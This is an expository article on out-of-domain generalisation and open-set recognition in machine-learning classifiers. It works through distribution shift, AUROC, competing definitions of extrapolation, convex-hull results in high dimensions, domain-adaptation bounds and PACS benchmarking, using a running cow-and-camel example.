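# Out-of-domain generalisation and open-set recognition as tests of extrapolation in machine learning

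## Training distributions, domains and unknown classes

Out-of-domain generalisation and open-set recognition both test a machine-learning classifier on data unlike its training data. A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. In out-of-domain generalisation, the list stays the same but the inputs come from a different source. For example, a classifier trained on X-rays from one hospital has to read X-rays from another. Open-set recognition adds inputs that belong to no class on the list, which the classifier should reject. Researchers need both tests because the ordinary test of a classifier covers neither situation.

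The usual illustration is a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A neural network is trained on labelled photographs of cows and camels, with most of the cows in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. It then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows a real case of this failure in a commercial image tagger. For a cow in a pasture, the tagger's top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes newer models that process pictures and text together and still associate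 objects with their usual backgrounds.

Suppose the developer tries two more pictures, a pencil drawing of a cow and a photograph of a horse. The drawing belongs to one of the classifier's two classes, cow and camel. The horse belongs to neither, but a classifier with no option to reject an image has to label it as one of them.

### What training does, and what the usual test measures

Write $x$ for a photograph and $y$ for its correct label. The *training distribution* $P(X,Y)$ is the probability distribution from which, by assumption, the training examples come. Here it is the distribution of pictures that this developer's way of collecting them tends to produce, pastures and deserts included. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake. Ideally the developer would choose the predictor $f$ with the smallest expected loss over the whole distribution,

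$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right].$$

Nobody can compute this, since nobody has the whole distribution. Training therefore minimises the average loss over the $n$ examples at hand,

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

This procedure is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). For a neural network, this means adjusting its numerical parameters in many small steps to reduce the average loss.

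The formula does not distinguish the animal from the meadow. Suppose the training set holds 1,000 photographs, half of each animal, and 95% of them have the usual background. A rule based only on the colour of the ground classifies 950 correctly. A rule based only on the shape of the animal might classify 930 correctly, because some animals are far away or half hidden. ERM selects the colour rule over the shape rule. A real network can combine both cues, and it will rely on colour to the extent that this lowers the average loss.

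A low training error proves little by itself, because a program that memorised every training photograph would have no training error. Developers therefore set some examples aside and measure the error on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, calculates how precise the measurement is. If the true error rate is $\epsilon$, the error measured on $n$ fresh examples has standard deviation $\sqrt{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)/n}$, which never exceeds $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. With 10,000 test photographs, two standard deviations are at most one percentage point, so the developer can be about 95% confident that the measured error is within one point of the true error. A stricter bound, which does not assume that $n$ is large, requires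 roughly 15,000 photographs for the same precision and confidence. The accuracy measured on the held-out examples is called *in-distribution accuracy*.

This guarantee is strong but narrow. It holds for any classifier, so one that uses the colour rule will also score about 95% on the held-out photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list the conditions it requires: the test data played no part in building the model, the test examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. Any broader conclusion needs further assumptions. They write this as $M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I$, where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models, $A$ the added assumptions and $I$ the inference. The beach cow comes from a different distribution, so the guarantee does not apply to it. The classifier may still get it right, but the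 95% score is no evidence either way without an assumption connecting beaches to pastures.

No training method removes that need. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case, using a classifier that tells cats from dogs. The pictures stay the same but every label flips, so people now call cats dogs and dogs cats. Nothing in the pictures reveals the change, and a classifier that had labelled every picture correctly now gets them all wrong.

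### Domains and kinds of shift

A *domain* is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) state the out-of-domain problem in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. The learner receives labelled datasets from domains $1,\dots,d_{\mathrm{tr}}$, each with its own distribution $P(X^d,Y^d)$, and is tested on domain $d_{\mathrm{tr}}+1$, from which it has received no data. Data from any distribution other than the training distribution is called *out-of-distribution* (OOD).

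Beery and colleagues used pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest to measure how much a change of domain can increase a classifier's errors. They trained the classifier on pictures from ten cameras, then tested it on pictures of the same species from those cameras on other days and from nine cameras at new locations. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these rates to 8% and 20%, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Since cropping removes most of the scenery, differences in scenery are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

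An ordinary test set would have hidden this gap, because researchers normally shuffle all the data before splitting them. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits, whose makers shuffled it so that the training and test sets contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling discards the record of what varies from one source to the next. In the cow example, if 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand in pasture and 90% in another, the difference suggests that pasture is incidental to being a cow, but this evidence is lost when the two collections are pooled.

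Distributions can shift in several ways, and the differences matter because each kind leaves something different for a classifier to rely on.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Cow and camel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | the inputs, $P(X)$ | the correct label for each input, $P(Y\mid X)$ | cows on beaches; drawings of cows |
| Label | the class proportions, $P(Y)$ | the look of each class, $P(X\mid Y)$ | the same sorts of photograph, but nine in ten now show camels |
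| Concept | the correct label for an input, $P(Y\mid X)$ | possibly the inputs | labellers decide that "cow" means adult females only, and bulls lose the label |
| Semantic | the set of classes | the meaning of the old labels | a horse |

Researchers use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses "label shift" as another name for semantic shift, whereas the textbook sense is a change in the proportions of familiar classes.

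Covariate shift is also more serious than its definition suggests. Under the definition, the relation between the whole photograph and the label stays the same, so a cow on a beach is still a cow. But for a classifier that uses only the colour of the ground, the relation between its input and the label has changed, which amounts to concept shift.

The standard remedy for covariate shift is to reweight each training example by the ratio $p_{\mathrm{test}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{train}}(x)$, so that pictures common in the test domain count for more. If 5% of the training cows stand on sand, for example, those pictures can receive extra weight. But if the training set contains only photographs, a drawing has zero training probability, so the ratio is infinite and there are no drawings to reweight. To classify drawings correctly, the model must rely on something else, such as a feature that photographs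 and drawings share.

### The two tests and their neighbours

*Out-of-domain generalisation* tests whether a model gives both the beach cow and the drawing the old label, "cow". *Open-set recognition* tests whether it leaves the horse unlabelled while still labelling the cows and camels correctly.

The two goals are in tension. A system that rejects everything unusual will reject the beach cow as well as the horse, while one that tolerates every change of appearance will accept the beach cow but may well call the horse a cow too, particularly if the horse is standing in a pasture. Yang and colleagues say that when both kinds of shift occur, a model should detect the semantic shift while staying robust to the covariate shift. They allow exceptions, such as medical imaging, where a developer may want the system to reject any image that differs from its training data, even if it shows a familiar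 disease.

Several related problems have similar names. Open-set recognition requires a model to classify inputs from known classes correctly and reject inputs from unknown ones. OOD detection literally means deciding whether an input comes from outside the training distribution, whatever the kind of shift. Most research under that name looks for semantic shift, and Yang and colleagues call detecting covariate shift controversial because classifiers are usually expected to handle it. Anomaly detection treats the training data as a single "normal" class and flags departures from it, without having to distinguish cows from camels. Zero-shot learning requires the model to name unseen classes rather than just reject them, using side information such as a written description of a horse.

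Researchers disagree about how far open-set recognition and OOD detection differ. Yang and colleagues regard both as the detection of new classes, benchmarked in different ways. Open-set recognition benchmarks usually split one dataset by class, training on some classes and holding out the rest, while OOD detection benchmarks take the unknowns from other datasets. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) instead assigns semantic shift to open-set recognition and covariate shift to OOD detection. The paper argues that the distinction matters because both shifts happen at once when a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has to detect pictures from Places, a collection of scenes. A high score then does not show whether the model reacted to the new classes or to the new style of picture.

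### Scoring a refusal

Accuracy, the fraction of labels that are correct, is enough to score examples like the beach cow and the drawing. Rejection of unknown classes requires a different measure, because any classifier can catch more unknowns by rejecting more inputs of every kind. The model computes a *novelty score* for each input and treats inputs above a threshold as unknown. One simple score is one minus the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class.

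For example, four photographs of known animals might have novelty scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and three of horses, an unknown class, might have scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 rejects two of the three horses but also one of the four known animals. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 rejects all the horses and half the known animals. Moving the threshold through every possible value traces a curve of the share of unknowns rejected against the share of knowns wrongly rejected. The area under this curve is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve).

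An easier way to reach the same number is to pair every horse with every known animal, which gives twelve pairs, and count how often the horse scores higher. The horse at 0.8 scores higher than all four known animals, the one at 0.6 higher than three, and the one at 0.3 higher than two. That makes nine out of twelve, an AUROC of 0.75. The AUROC is therefore the probability that a random unknown input gets a higher novelty score than a random known one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

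The 0.75 depends only on how the scores are ranked. Doubling every score would leave it unchanged, so it can't be used to choose a threshold for actual use. It also doesn't measure whether the cows that pass get the label "cow", so researchers report ordinary accuracy alongside it. Finally, it depends on which unknowns are in the test. The same classifier would probably do better if the horses were replaced with lorries.

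### From a passed test to a claim about causes

A good score on these tests invites a chain of reasoning:

1. The model passes the test.
2. So it extrapolates, meaning roughly that it gets things right beyond what its training data covered.
3. So it has learned what causes the label: what makes the animal a cow, rather than what tends to surround cows.

In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, each "so" needs an assumption of its own.

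Passing a test is evidence of extrapolation only if the test changed something the model was relying on. If the new domain consists of crayon drawings of cows on green grass, a model that identifies cows by the green background still passes. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many widely used benchmarks have this defect because their test data do not break the misleading associations, or *shortcuts*, that the benchmarks are supposed to expose. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays that used chest tubes as a cue, although doctors insert these tubes after the diagnosis. A second hospital would be a new domain, but if its patients also had their tubes in, the model could pass there for the same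 bad reason. Refusals can also mislead. If every horse in the test stands in a stable, the novelty score may rise because of the straw rather than the horse.

A failed test is also hard to interpret. One benchmark for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, sorts animal photographs into easy and hard groups by CLIP's own accuracy, and uses the hard group to test the effect of unusual backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that most of the failures were confusions between very similar classes, which may have nothing to do with the background.

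There is also a logical gap in concluding that a model has captured causes because it extrapolates. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report a view, which they trace to Arjovsky and colleagues, that models fail out of distribution because they rely on easier correlations instead of capturing the causal factors. If so, a model that captures the causal factors will succeed, but a model that succeeds may not have captured them. For example, if farmers put yellow tags in their cows' ears both on the beach and in the pasture, a classifier that detected only the tags would pass the beach test but fail on the untagged drawing.

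*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives one condition for using an out-of-domain score as a proxy for causal learning. The test data must reverse or sufficiently weaken the non-causal associations from training. Reversing them for the cow classifier would mean testing it on camels in pasture with ear tags and cows in the desert without them.

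## What extrapolation means for a learned model

In ordinary statistics, extrapolation is prediction beyond the range of the data. With one input variable, the range is obvious, so a model fitted to temperatures between 0 and 30 degrees extrapolates at 40. A photograph has thousands of input variables, at least one per pixel, and researchers have extended the idea to such inputs in at least four ways, which give different results even in simple cases.

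### Four definitions, six cases

The *hull definition* is geometric. The convex hull of the training points $x_1,\dots,x_N$ is the set of all their weighted averages,

$$\mathrm{Hull}=\Big\{\sum_i \alpha_i x_i \;:\; \alpha_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i \alpha_i=1\Big\}.$$

In two dimensions this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A model extrapolates when its input lies outside.

The *support definition* replaces the training points with the distribution they were drawn from. The support of that distribution is roughly the set of inputs it can produce. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define a model's extrapolation error as its expected loss against the true function $g$ on inputs outside the support.

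Under the *domain definition*, a model extrapolates when its input comes from a source that was absent from training. This is the setting of out-of-domain generalisation. The training method Risk Extrapolation (REx) takes its name from a related idea.

The *mechanism definition* looks at the process that generates the data. Suppose an animal $a$ turns up, stands against a background $b$, appears in a picture $x$ and receives a label $y$. The whole process then has the probability

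$$p(a)\,p(b\mid a)\,p(x\mid a,b)\,p(y\mid a),$$

and a model extrapolates when at least one of these factors differs from what it was in training.

The table applies all four to the cow and camel classifier. "Yes" means that the case counts as extrapolation.

| Case | Hull | Support | Domain | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new photograph of a cow in pasture, from a training camera | yes | no | no | no |
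| A half-and-half blend of two training photographs | no | yes | yes | yes, $p(x\mid a,b)$ |
| A cow on sand at a new ranch, where a few training cows also stood on sand | yes | no | yes | yes, $p(b\mid a)$ |
| A pencil drawing of a cow | yes | yes | yes | yes, $p(x\mid a,b)$ |
| A horse in front of a training camera | yes | yes | no | yes, $p(a)$ |
| A new photograph from a training camera, after people swap the words "cow" and "camel" | yes | no | only if new labels make a new source | yes, $p(y\mid a)$ |

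The hull definition gets the first two rows backwards. It counts an ordinary test photograph as extrapolation, for reasons the next subsection explains. It counts a double exposure as interpolation because the image is a weighted average of training points, even though no camera at the ranch would take it.

The support definition classifies those two rows sensibly, but nobody can observe the support of a distribution over photographs. The definition also excludes nothing when the distribution is Gaussian, because a Gaussian gives some probability to every region of space, however remote. In practice, researchers have to ask how dense the training data are near an input.

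One can easily tell whether a domain is new from records of where the data came from, but a new source may produce much the same pictures as the old ones. The mechanism definition is the most informative of the four but the hardest to apply, because it requires knowing how the data were generated. It also includes cases where the labels are swapped, in which no model can be expected to generalise.

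### The convex hull in high dimensions

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) disputes the belief that neural networks work well because they interpolate between training examples. It argues that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of any dataset that people could realistically collect. Networks therefore almost always extrapolate, in the sense of making predictions outside that hull. Since they still do well on new images, extrapolation in this sense is neither something to avoid nor a sign of poor performance.

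The mathematics is cleanest for Gaussian data, where every coordinate of every point is an independent draw from the standard bell curve. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, give a version of a threshold first found by Peter Pivovarov. For any small $\varepsilon>0$, as the dimension $d$ grows,

$$P(\text{new point in hull of } N \text{ points})\to\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } N\le e^{(1/2-\varepsilon)d}\\ 1 & \text{if } N\ge e^{(1/2+\varepsilon)d}.\end{cases}$$

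For $d=100$ the threshold is around $e^{50}$, or $5\times10^{21}$ points. The ImageNet training set that Balestriero and colleagues used has about a million images.

A short calculation shows where such numbers come from. The squared distance of a new point from the centre is a sum of 100 squares that average 1 each, so the point lies about 10 from the centre. If every training point is projected onto the line from the centre through the new point, each projection is a single draw from the bell curve and exceeds 10 with probability $7.6\times10^{-24}$. If none exceeds 10, a flat boundary separates the new point from all the training points, so it is outside their hull. On average, it takes about $10^{23}$ training points to get one projection past 10.

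Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021), in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*, prove a general inequality that turns this into a range. The number of points needed for an even chance of enclosing a given point lies between $1/(2p)$ and $(3d+1)/p$, where $p$ is the smallest probability of any half-space containing that point. Here the range is $7\times10^{22}$ to $4\times10^{25}$. These figures exceed $e^{50}$ because the threshold formula ignores factors that grow more slowly than an exponential. Kabluchko and Zaporozhets (2017), in *Absorption probabilities for Gaussian polytopes, and regular spherical simplices*, derive an exact formula for finite numbers of Gaussian points.

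Balestriero and colleagues start with a different case, points spread evenly through a ball, and their theorem for it is wrong. They give the threshold as $2^{d/2}/d$, which is about $10^{13}$ for $d=100$. Bonnet and colleagues' result for the ball is roughly $d^{(d+1)/2}$, or $10^{101}$, which strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion. The smaller number is instead roughly how many points it takes before any one of them lands inside the hull of the others.

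The problem can remain even if real images, which aren't Gaussian, occupy very little of pixel space. Balestriero and colleagues tested this first on artificial data. Points along a single curve that winds through many dimensions still required exponentially many samples, even though one number fixes a position on the curve. Gaussian points confined to a flat four-dimensional slice did not, however many empty dimensions surrounded the slice. The number of samples needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data.

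They then tested MNIST's handwritten digits, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of photographs. They reduced each image to a central patch or a blurred, coarser copy, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped exponentially as they kept more pixels, and was negligible well before they reached the full image. The features that a trained network computes behaved similarly. They picked 10, 20 or 30 features at random from the 512 in a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the share of ImageNet test images inside the hull was 90%, 26% and 1% respectively. Solving the Gaussian threshold for the dimension gives $2\ln N$, or about 28 for a million points, which is roughly consistent with these results.

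Earlier the same year, Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull. The test images were still fairly close to it. The farthest one in CIFAR-10 was about 3,500 units away, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter of 13,621. Randomly shuffling the pixel values made the distances orders of magnitude larger.

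These results are about sample sizes and dimensions. They don't show that networks can handle drawings or beaches, because the images came from the ordinary test sets. And since nearly every test image is outside the hull, being outside can't explain why a network gets some of them right and others wrong. Balestriero and colleagues accept this and call for better geometric definitions. The hull remains usable when there are few variables. *Everything all at once* (2025) applies it to people's exposure to seven pesticides, but warns that regions inside the hull may still hold little or no data. For machine-learning models of atoms and molecules, *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) calls it impractical, because in high dimensions it marks most points as out-of-distribution.

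### Distance instead of membership

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that Balestriero and colleagues had tested for membership of the convex hull in the wrong space. For example, two units in a network might respond to a single quantity, one most strongly when it is low and the other when it is high. As the quantity moves from one training value to another, the pair of responses traces a curve that bends away from the straight line between its ends. Every intermediate point on the curve is outside the convex hull of the two ends, although the quantity stays within its training range.

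To find the underlying quantities, Bonnasse-Gahot took networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained an autoencoder on the activity of their last hidden layer, which had 128 units. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. When he fed the rebuilt activity back into the classifier, eight numbers in the middle layer, sometimes four, were enough to preserve the accuracy. In this compressed space, almost all test images lay inside the hull of the training images, while with 16 numbers about half did.

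Bonnasse-Gahot's result applies to the compressed space, not the hidden layer itself. Bonnasse-Gahot agrees that most test points in the 128-unit layer are still outside the hull of the training data, and Yousefzadeh found the same in a 64-dimensional layer of another network. Compression may also mislead. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight standard methods of dimensionality reduction to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner is outside the hull of the others, but the two-dimensional plots made corners appear to be inside it. Bonnasse-Gahot's autoencoder at least kept the information the classifier needed. The bigger problem is that tens of thousands of training points in eight dimensions will enclose nearly any new point from the same distribution, so finding a test point inside the hull is not very informative.

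His second, more useful experiment took place in the 16-dimensional space, where test images fell both inside and outside the hull. He used hull membership and distance to the nearest training example to predict whether the network would classify an image correctly. Distance was the stronger predictor, and the effect of membership was inconsistent across networks and datasets. Images close to a training example were likely to be classified correctly even if they were outside the hull, and images far from any example were more likely to be misclassified even if they were inside it. For some measures of distance, this pattern did not hold in the plainest networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly overall.

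Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that these networks interpolate, in the sense that they do well near their training data. But he too used ordinary test sets. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) goes slightly further by testing a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits on printed ones. Accuracy was fairly high for seven of the ten digits and poor for the other three. It tended to be higher where the printed digits resembled the training data in the network's tangent features, which describe how small changes in the network's parameters would affect its output for a given input. This correlation covers only a few classes, but it is consistent with Bonnasse-Gahot's conclusion.

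*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) says that both camps are probably right: most predictions are extrapolation when judged by the convex hull of the training data, but close to interpolation on the lower-dimensional surface where the data lie. That seems fair, since the dispute is largely about what "extrapolation" means. The rest of it is about whether networks do well far from that surface, which needs different experiments.

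### What networks do far from their data

Most simple networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. With a single input variable and one hidden layer, such a network computes

$$f(x)=c+\sum_i a_i\max(0,\,w_i x+b_i).$$

Each term is flat on one side of a single kink and slopes in a straight line on the other. Beyond the last kink, every term is a straight line, so their sum, the network's output, is also a straight line.

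In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) work through the example of a network trained on $y=x^2$ with inputs between $-3$ and 3. Inside that range, the network fits the curve closely with short straight pieces. The curve has slope 6 at $x=3$, and a network that has learned this slope continues along the tangent, $6x-9$. It predicts 51 instead of 100 at $x=10$, and 591 instead of 10,000 at $x=100$.

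The formula shows only that the output eventually becomes straight. Xu and colleagues prove that this happens quickly for an idealised two-layer network, infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps. Along any ray from the origin, the slope comes within $\epsilon$ of a constant by a distance of order $1/\epsilon$. In their experiments with real networks, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range always had an $R^2$ above 0.99. The linear behaviour depends on where the training and test data lie relative to the origin. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) analyses the reverse arrangement, with the training data very far from the origin and the test point near it, and finds quadratic behaviour instead.

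Networks with other activation functions fail differently. Rocha and colleagues fitted the same parabola with sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, and the network's output flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, the output grew roughly linearly on both sides, reaching about 1,100 at $x=200$, where the parabola's value is 40,000.

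Extrapolating in a straight line is sometimes correct. A ReLU network trained on $|x|$ over an interval containing the corner at zero extrapolates almost perfectly. Xu and colleagues prove that the idealised network recovers linear functions of many variables everywhere, provided that the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant in training, or allowed some inputs only one sign, errors outside the training range became much larger. They connect this with data in which camels appear only in deserts, where the condition fails because some combinations of features are missing. They also explain that networks designed for graphs can find shortest paths in graphs larger than any in training because the designers built the necessary non-linear step into the architecture, which left only a linear part to learn.

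So success depends on whether the network's built-in way of continuing happens to suit the function. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) shows why data can't settle the matter. Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the function $\sin x$ and the first five terms of its Taylor series,

$$x-\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^5}{5!}-\frac{x^7}{7!}+\frac{x^9}{9!},$$

never differ by more than 0.007. At $2\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. With a little noise in the training data, no learner could tell which of the two had produced them. For any finite window there are infinitely many such rivals. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) makes the same complaint about flexible models in general: they assume almost nothing about how the data arose, which helps where data are plentiful and leaves their behaviour arbitrary where data are missing.

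Recent theory therefore adds assumptions about the target function. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) proves guarantees of stable extrapolation for sufficiently regular functions. Earlier guarantees weakened as the test distribution moved away from the training distribution. The new ones depend only on the region the test inputs come from, not on how they are distributed within it.

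Rocha and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when it computes something structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. This standard is reasonable for predicting numbers but too strict for predicting labels. Suppose the task is to decide whether $x^2$ is greater than 4. The ReLU network fits the curve well around $x=2$, so it puts the boundary in about the right place. From $x=3$ outwards, both $x^2$ and the network's output, $6x-9$, stay above 4, so the label remains correct even though the error in the output grows without limit. A classifier can therefore pass a test far from its training data without having learned the function, and out-of-domain generalisation and open-set recognition are both tests of classifiers.

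With images, networks often do something different from shooting off in a straight line. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to drift towards the *optimal constant solution*, the best single answer for a model that cannot see its input:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}}=\arg\min_{f}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(f,y_i).$$

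"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often move towards a constant, close to the one that would minimise average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of cows and camels, that constant is 50% for each. The study measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. Across eight datasets, the easier this was, the closer the predictions came to the constant. The test sets included sketches of ImageNet classes, clip art of household objects, and skin images from patients in other countries. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the networks' later layers, so the output was determined mainly by constant terms that the network adds regardless of the input.

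The trend has exceptions. Images deliberately altered to fool a digit classifier pushed its predictions away from the constant. Speckled noise in photographs of faces had the same effect on a network that estimated age. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles. The evidence from text is weaker than the rest because Kang and colleagues kept only the product reviews that the model had misclassified, and a model's incorrect predictions tend to be less confident anyway.

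To explain how both results can be right, Rocha and colleagues point to softmax, the final step that turns a classifier's outputs into bounded probabilities, to normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, and to the high dimension of the inputs. Normalisation can't be essential, because Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks without it. A more basic difference is what "far" means. Xu and colleagues follow a ray outwards without end, but an image can't go very far along any ray because its pixels have a maximum brightness. An image becomes unfamiliar by being blurred, rotated or redrawn, and it may then fail to trigger the features the network learned. The drift is only a tendency, and other researchers have shown that ReLU classifiers can make extremely confident predictions far from their data.

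### Which definition each test can bear on

Neither test can bear on the hull definition, since the images in an ordinary test set already lie outside the hull.

Out-of-domain generalisation tests extrapolation under the domain definition by construction. Under the support definition, it depends on the new domain. Drawings qualify if all the training images were photographs. A new ranch with the same kinds of scene may not, even if the model is less accurate there, because a change in how often each scene occurs can be enough to lower accuracy. To apply the mechanism definition, the tester has to know which factor of the process changed and whether the model's shortcut depended on it. A move to the beach changes $p(b\mid a)$, which the colour rule depends on, while a new camera in the same pasture changes only $p(x\mid a,b)$.

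Open-set recognition is relevant mainly to the support definition of extrapolation, and only to part of it. A horse photographed by a familiar camera lies outside the training support without coming from a new domain. But Xu and colleagues' extrapolation error compares a prediction with the correct answer, and the classifier has no label for the horse. A model that rejects the horse has detected that the image is unfamiliar but hasn't classified it correctly. A high AUROC is therefore evidence that a model can detect unfamiliar inputs, which is a different ability from predicting correctly on them.

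## How out-of-domain generalisation is measured

An out-of-domain score should indicate how a model would do on sources that nobody has collected yet, and Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, set out two ways to make this precise. Both start from a distribution $\mathcal{E}$ over domains, such as all the places where a wildlife survey might put a camera. If $L_p(f)$ is the expected loss of a predictor $f$ in domain $p$, the average-case aim is to minimise

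$$L^{\mathcal{E}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mathcal{E}}\left[L_p(f)\right].$$

The worst-case aim is to minimise the largest $L_p(f)$ over every domain that $\mathcal{E}$ can produce. A learner can't compute either quantity, so empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises the average loss over the training examples instead.

### Why a guarantee needs an assumption

Good results in the training domains don't restrict what happens in the next one, where people might use every label the other way round, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs. Any guarantee therefore rests on an assumption that links the domains. The best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to a classifier $h$ that chooses between two classes, learns in a source domain $S$ and then has to work in a target domain $T$:

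$$\epsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)+\lambda.$$

The left side is the error in the target domain. The first term on the right is the error in the source domain, which an ordinary held-out test can measure.

The second term is a divergence between the domains. The classifier comes from a set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidates, and any two candidates disagree on some share of the pictures in each domain. The divergence is twice the largest difference between the shares in $S$ and $T$, over all pairs of candidates.

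The last term, $\lambda$, is the best joint error, meaning the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single candidate achieves.

Let $h^*$ be the candidate with the lowest joint error. In the target domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in the target exceeds their rate in the source by at most half the divergence. In the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

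Suppose the only two candidates for telling cows from camels are the colour rule, with a source error of 5%, and the shape rule, with 7%. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 11.3% of the source pictures. In the target domain, every cow stands on sand and every camel in pasture, so the colour rule is always wrong, while the shape rule still errs on 7%. The two now disagree on 93% of pictures. Half the divergence is the difference between these two rates, 81.7 points, and $\lambda$ is the sum of the shape rule's source and target errors, 7 + 7 = 14 points. The bound for the colour rule is 100.7%, and its true error is 100%. The bound for the shape rule is 102.7%, although its true error is 7%. The two bounds differ only in the source error, so choosing the classifier with the lowest bound means choosing the colour rule.

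Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" doesn't change the pictures, so the divergence is zero. But every classifier's error rates before and after the swap sum to 100%, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the bound is useless.

One can estimate the divergence from unlabelled pictures by training a second classifier to tell the two domains apart. The better it does, the larger the divergence. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues were mainly interested in learners that have some target data, even if unlabelled. In out-of-domain generalisation the learner has no target data, so one has to assume that both terms are small.

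Li and colleagues instead assume that the training domains and the test domain are independent draws from $\mathcal{E}$. Their bound adds several terms to the average training loss. One of them, $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, depends only on the number of training domains $n$ and the confidence level $1-2\delta$. With three domains and 95% confidence, this term is 2.6, although the loss can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 2,000 domains, however many pictures each one contains, and benchmarks typically have three to six.

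### Leave-one-domain-out testing on PACS

Since theory guarantees so little, researchers rely on experiments. A common dataset is PACS, which has 9,991 pictures of seven classes in four domains: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. With the settings of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, a test goes like this:

1. Set one domain aside, say the sketches.
2. Split each of the other three into 80% for training and 20% for validation.
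3. Take a network pretrained on ImageNet and train it on the three 80% portions, once for each of 20 random choices of hyperparameters. These are settings, such as the learning rate, that training itself doesn't adjust.
4. Choose the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled 20% portions.
5. Measure its accuracy on the sketches.
6. Repeat with each of the other domains set aside, and average the four accuracies.

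ERM scored 97.8% on photographs, 88.1% on art, 79.1% on sketches and 77.9% on cartoons, for an average of 85.7%. Each of the four figures comes from a separate set of networks, with its own training data and possibly its own hyperparameters, so the average does not describe any single network.

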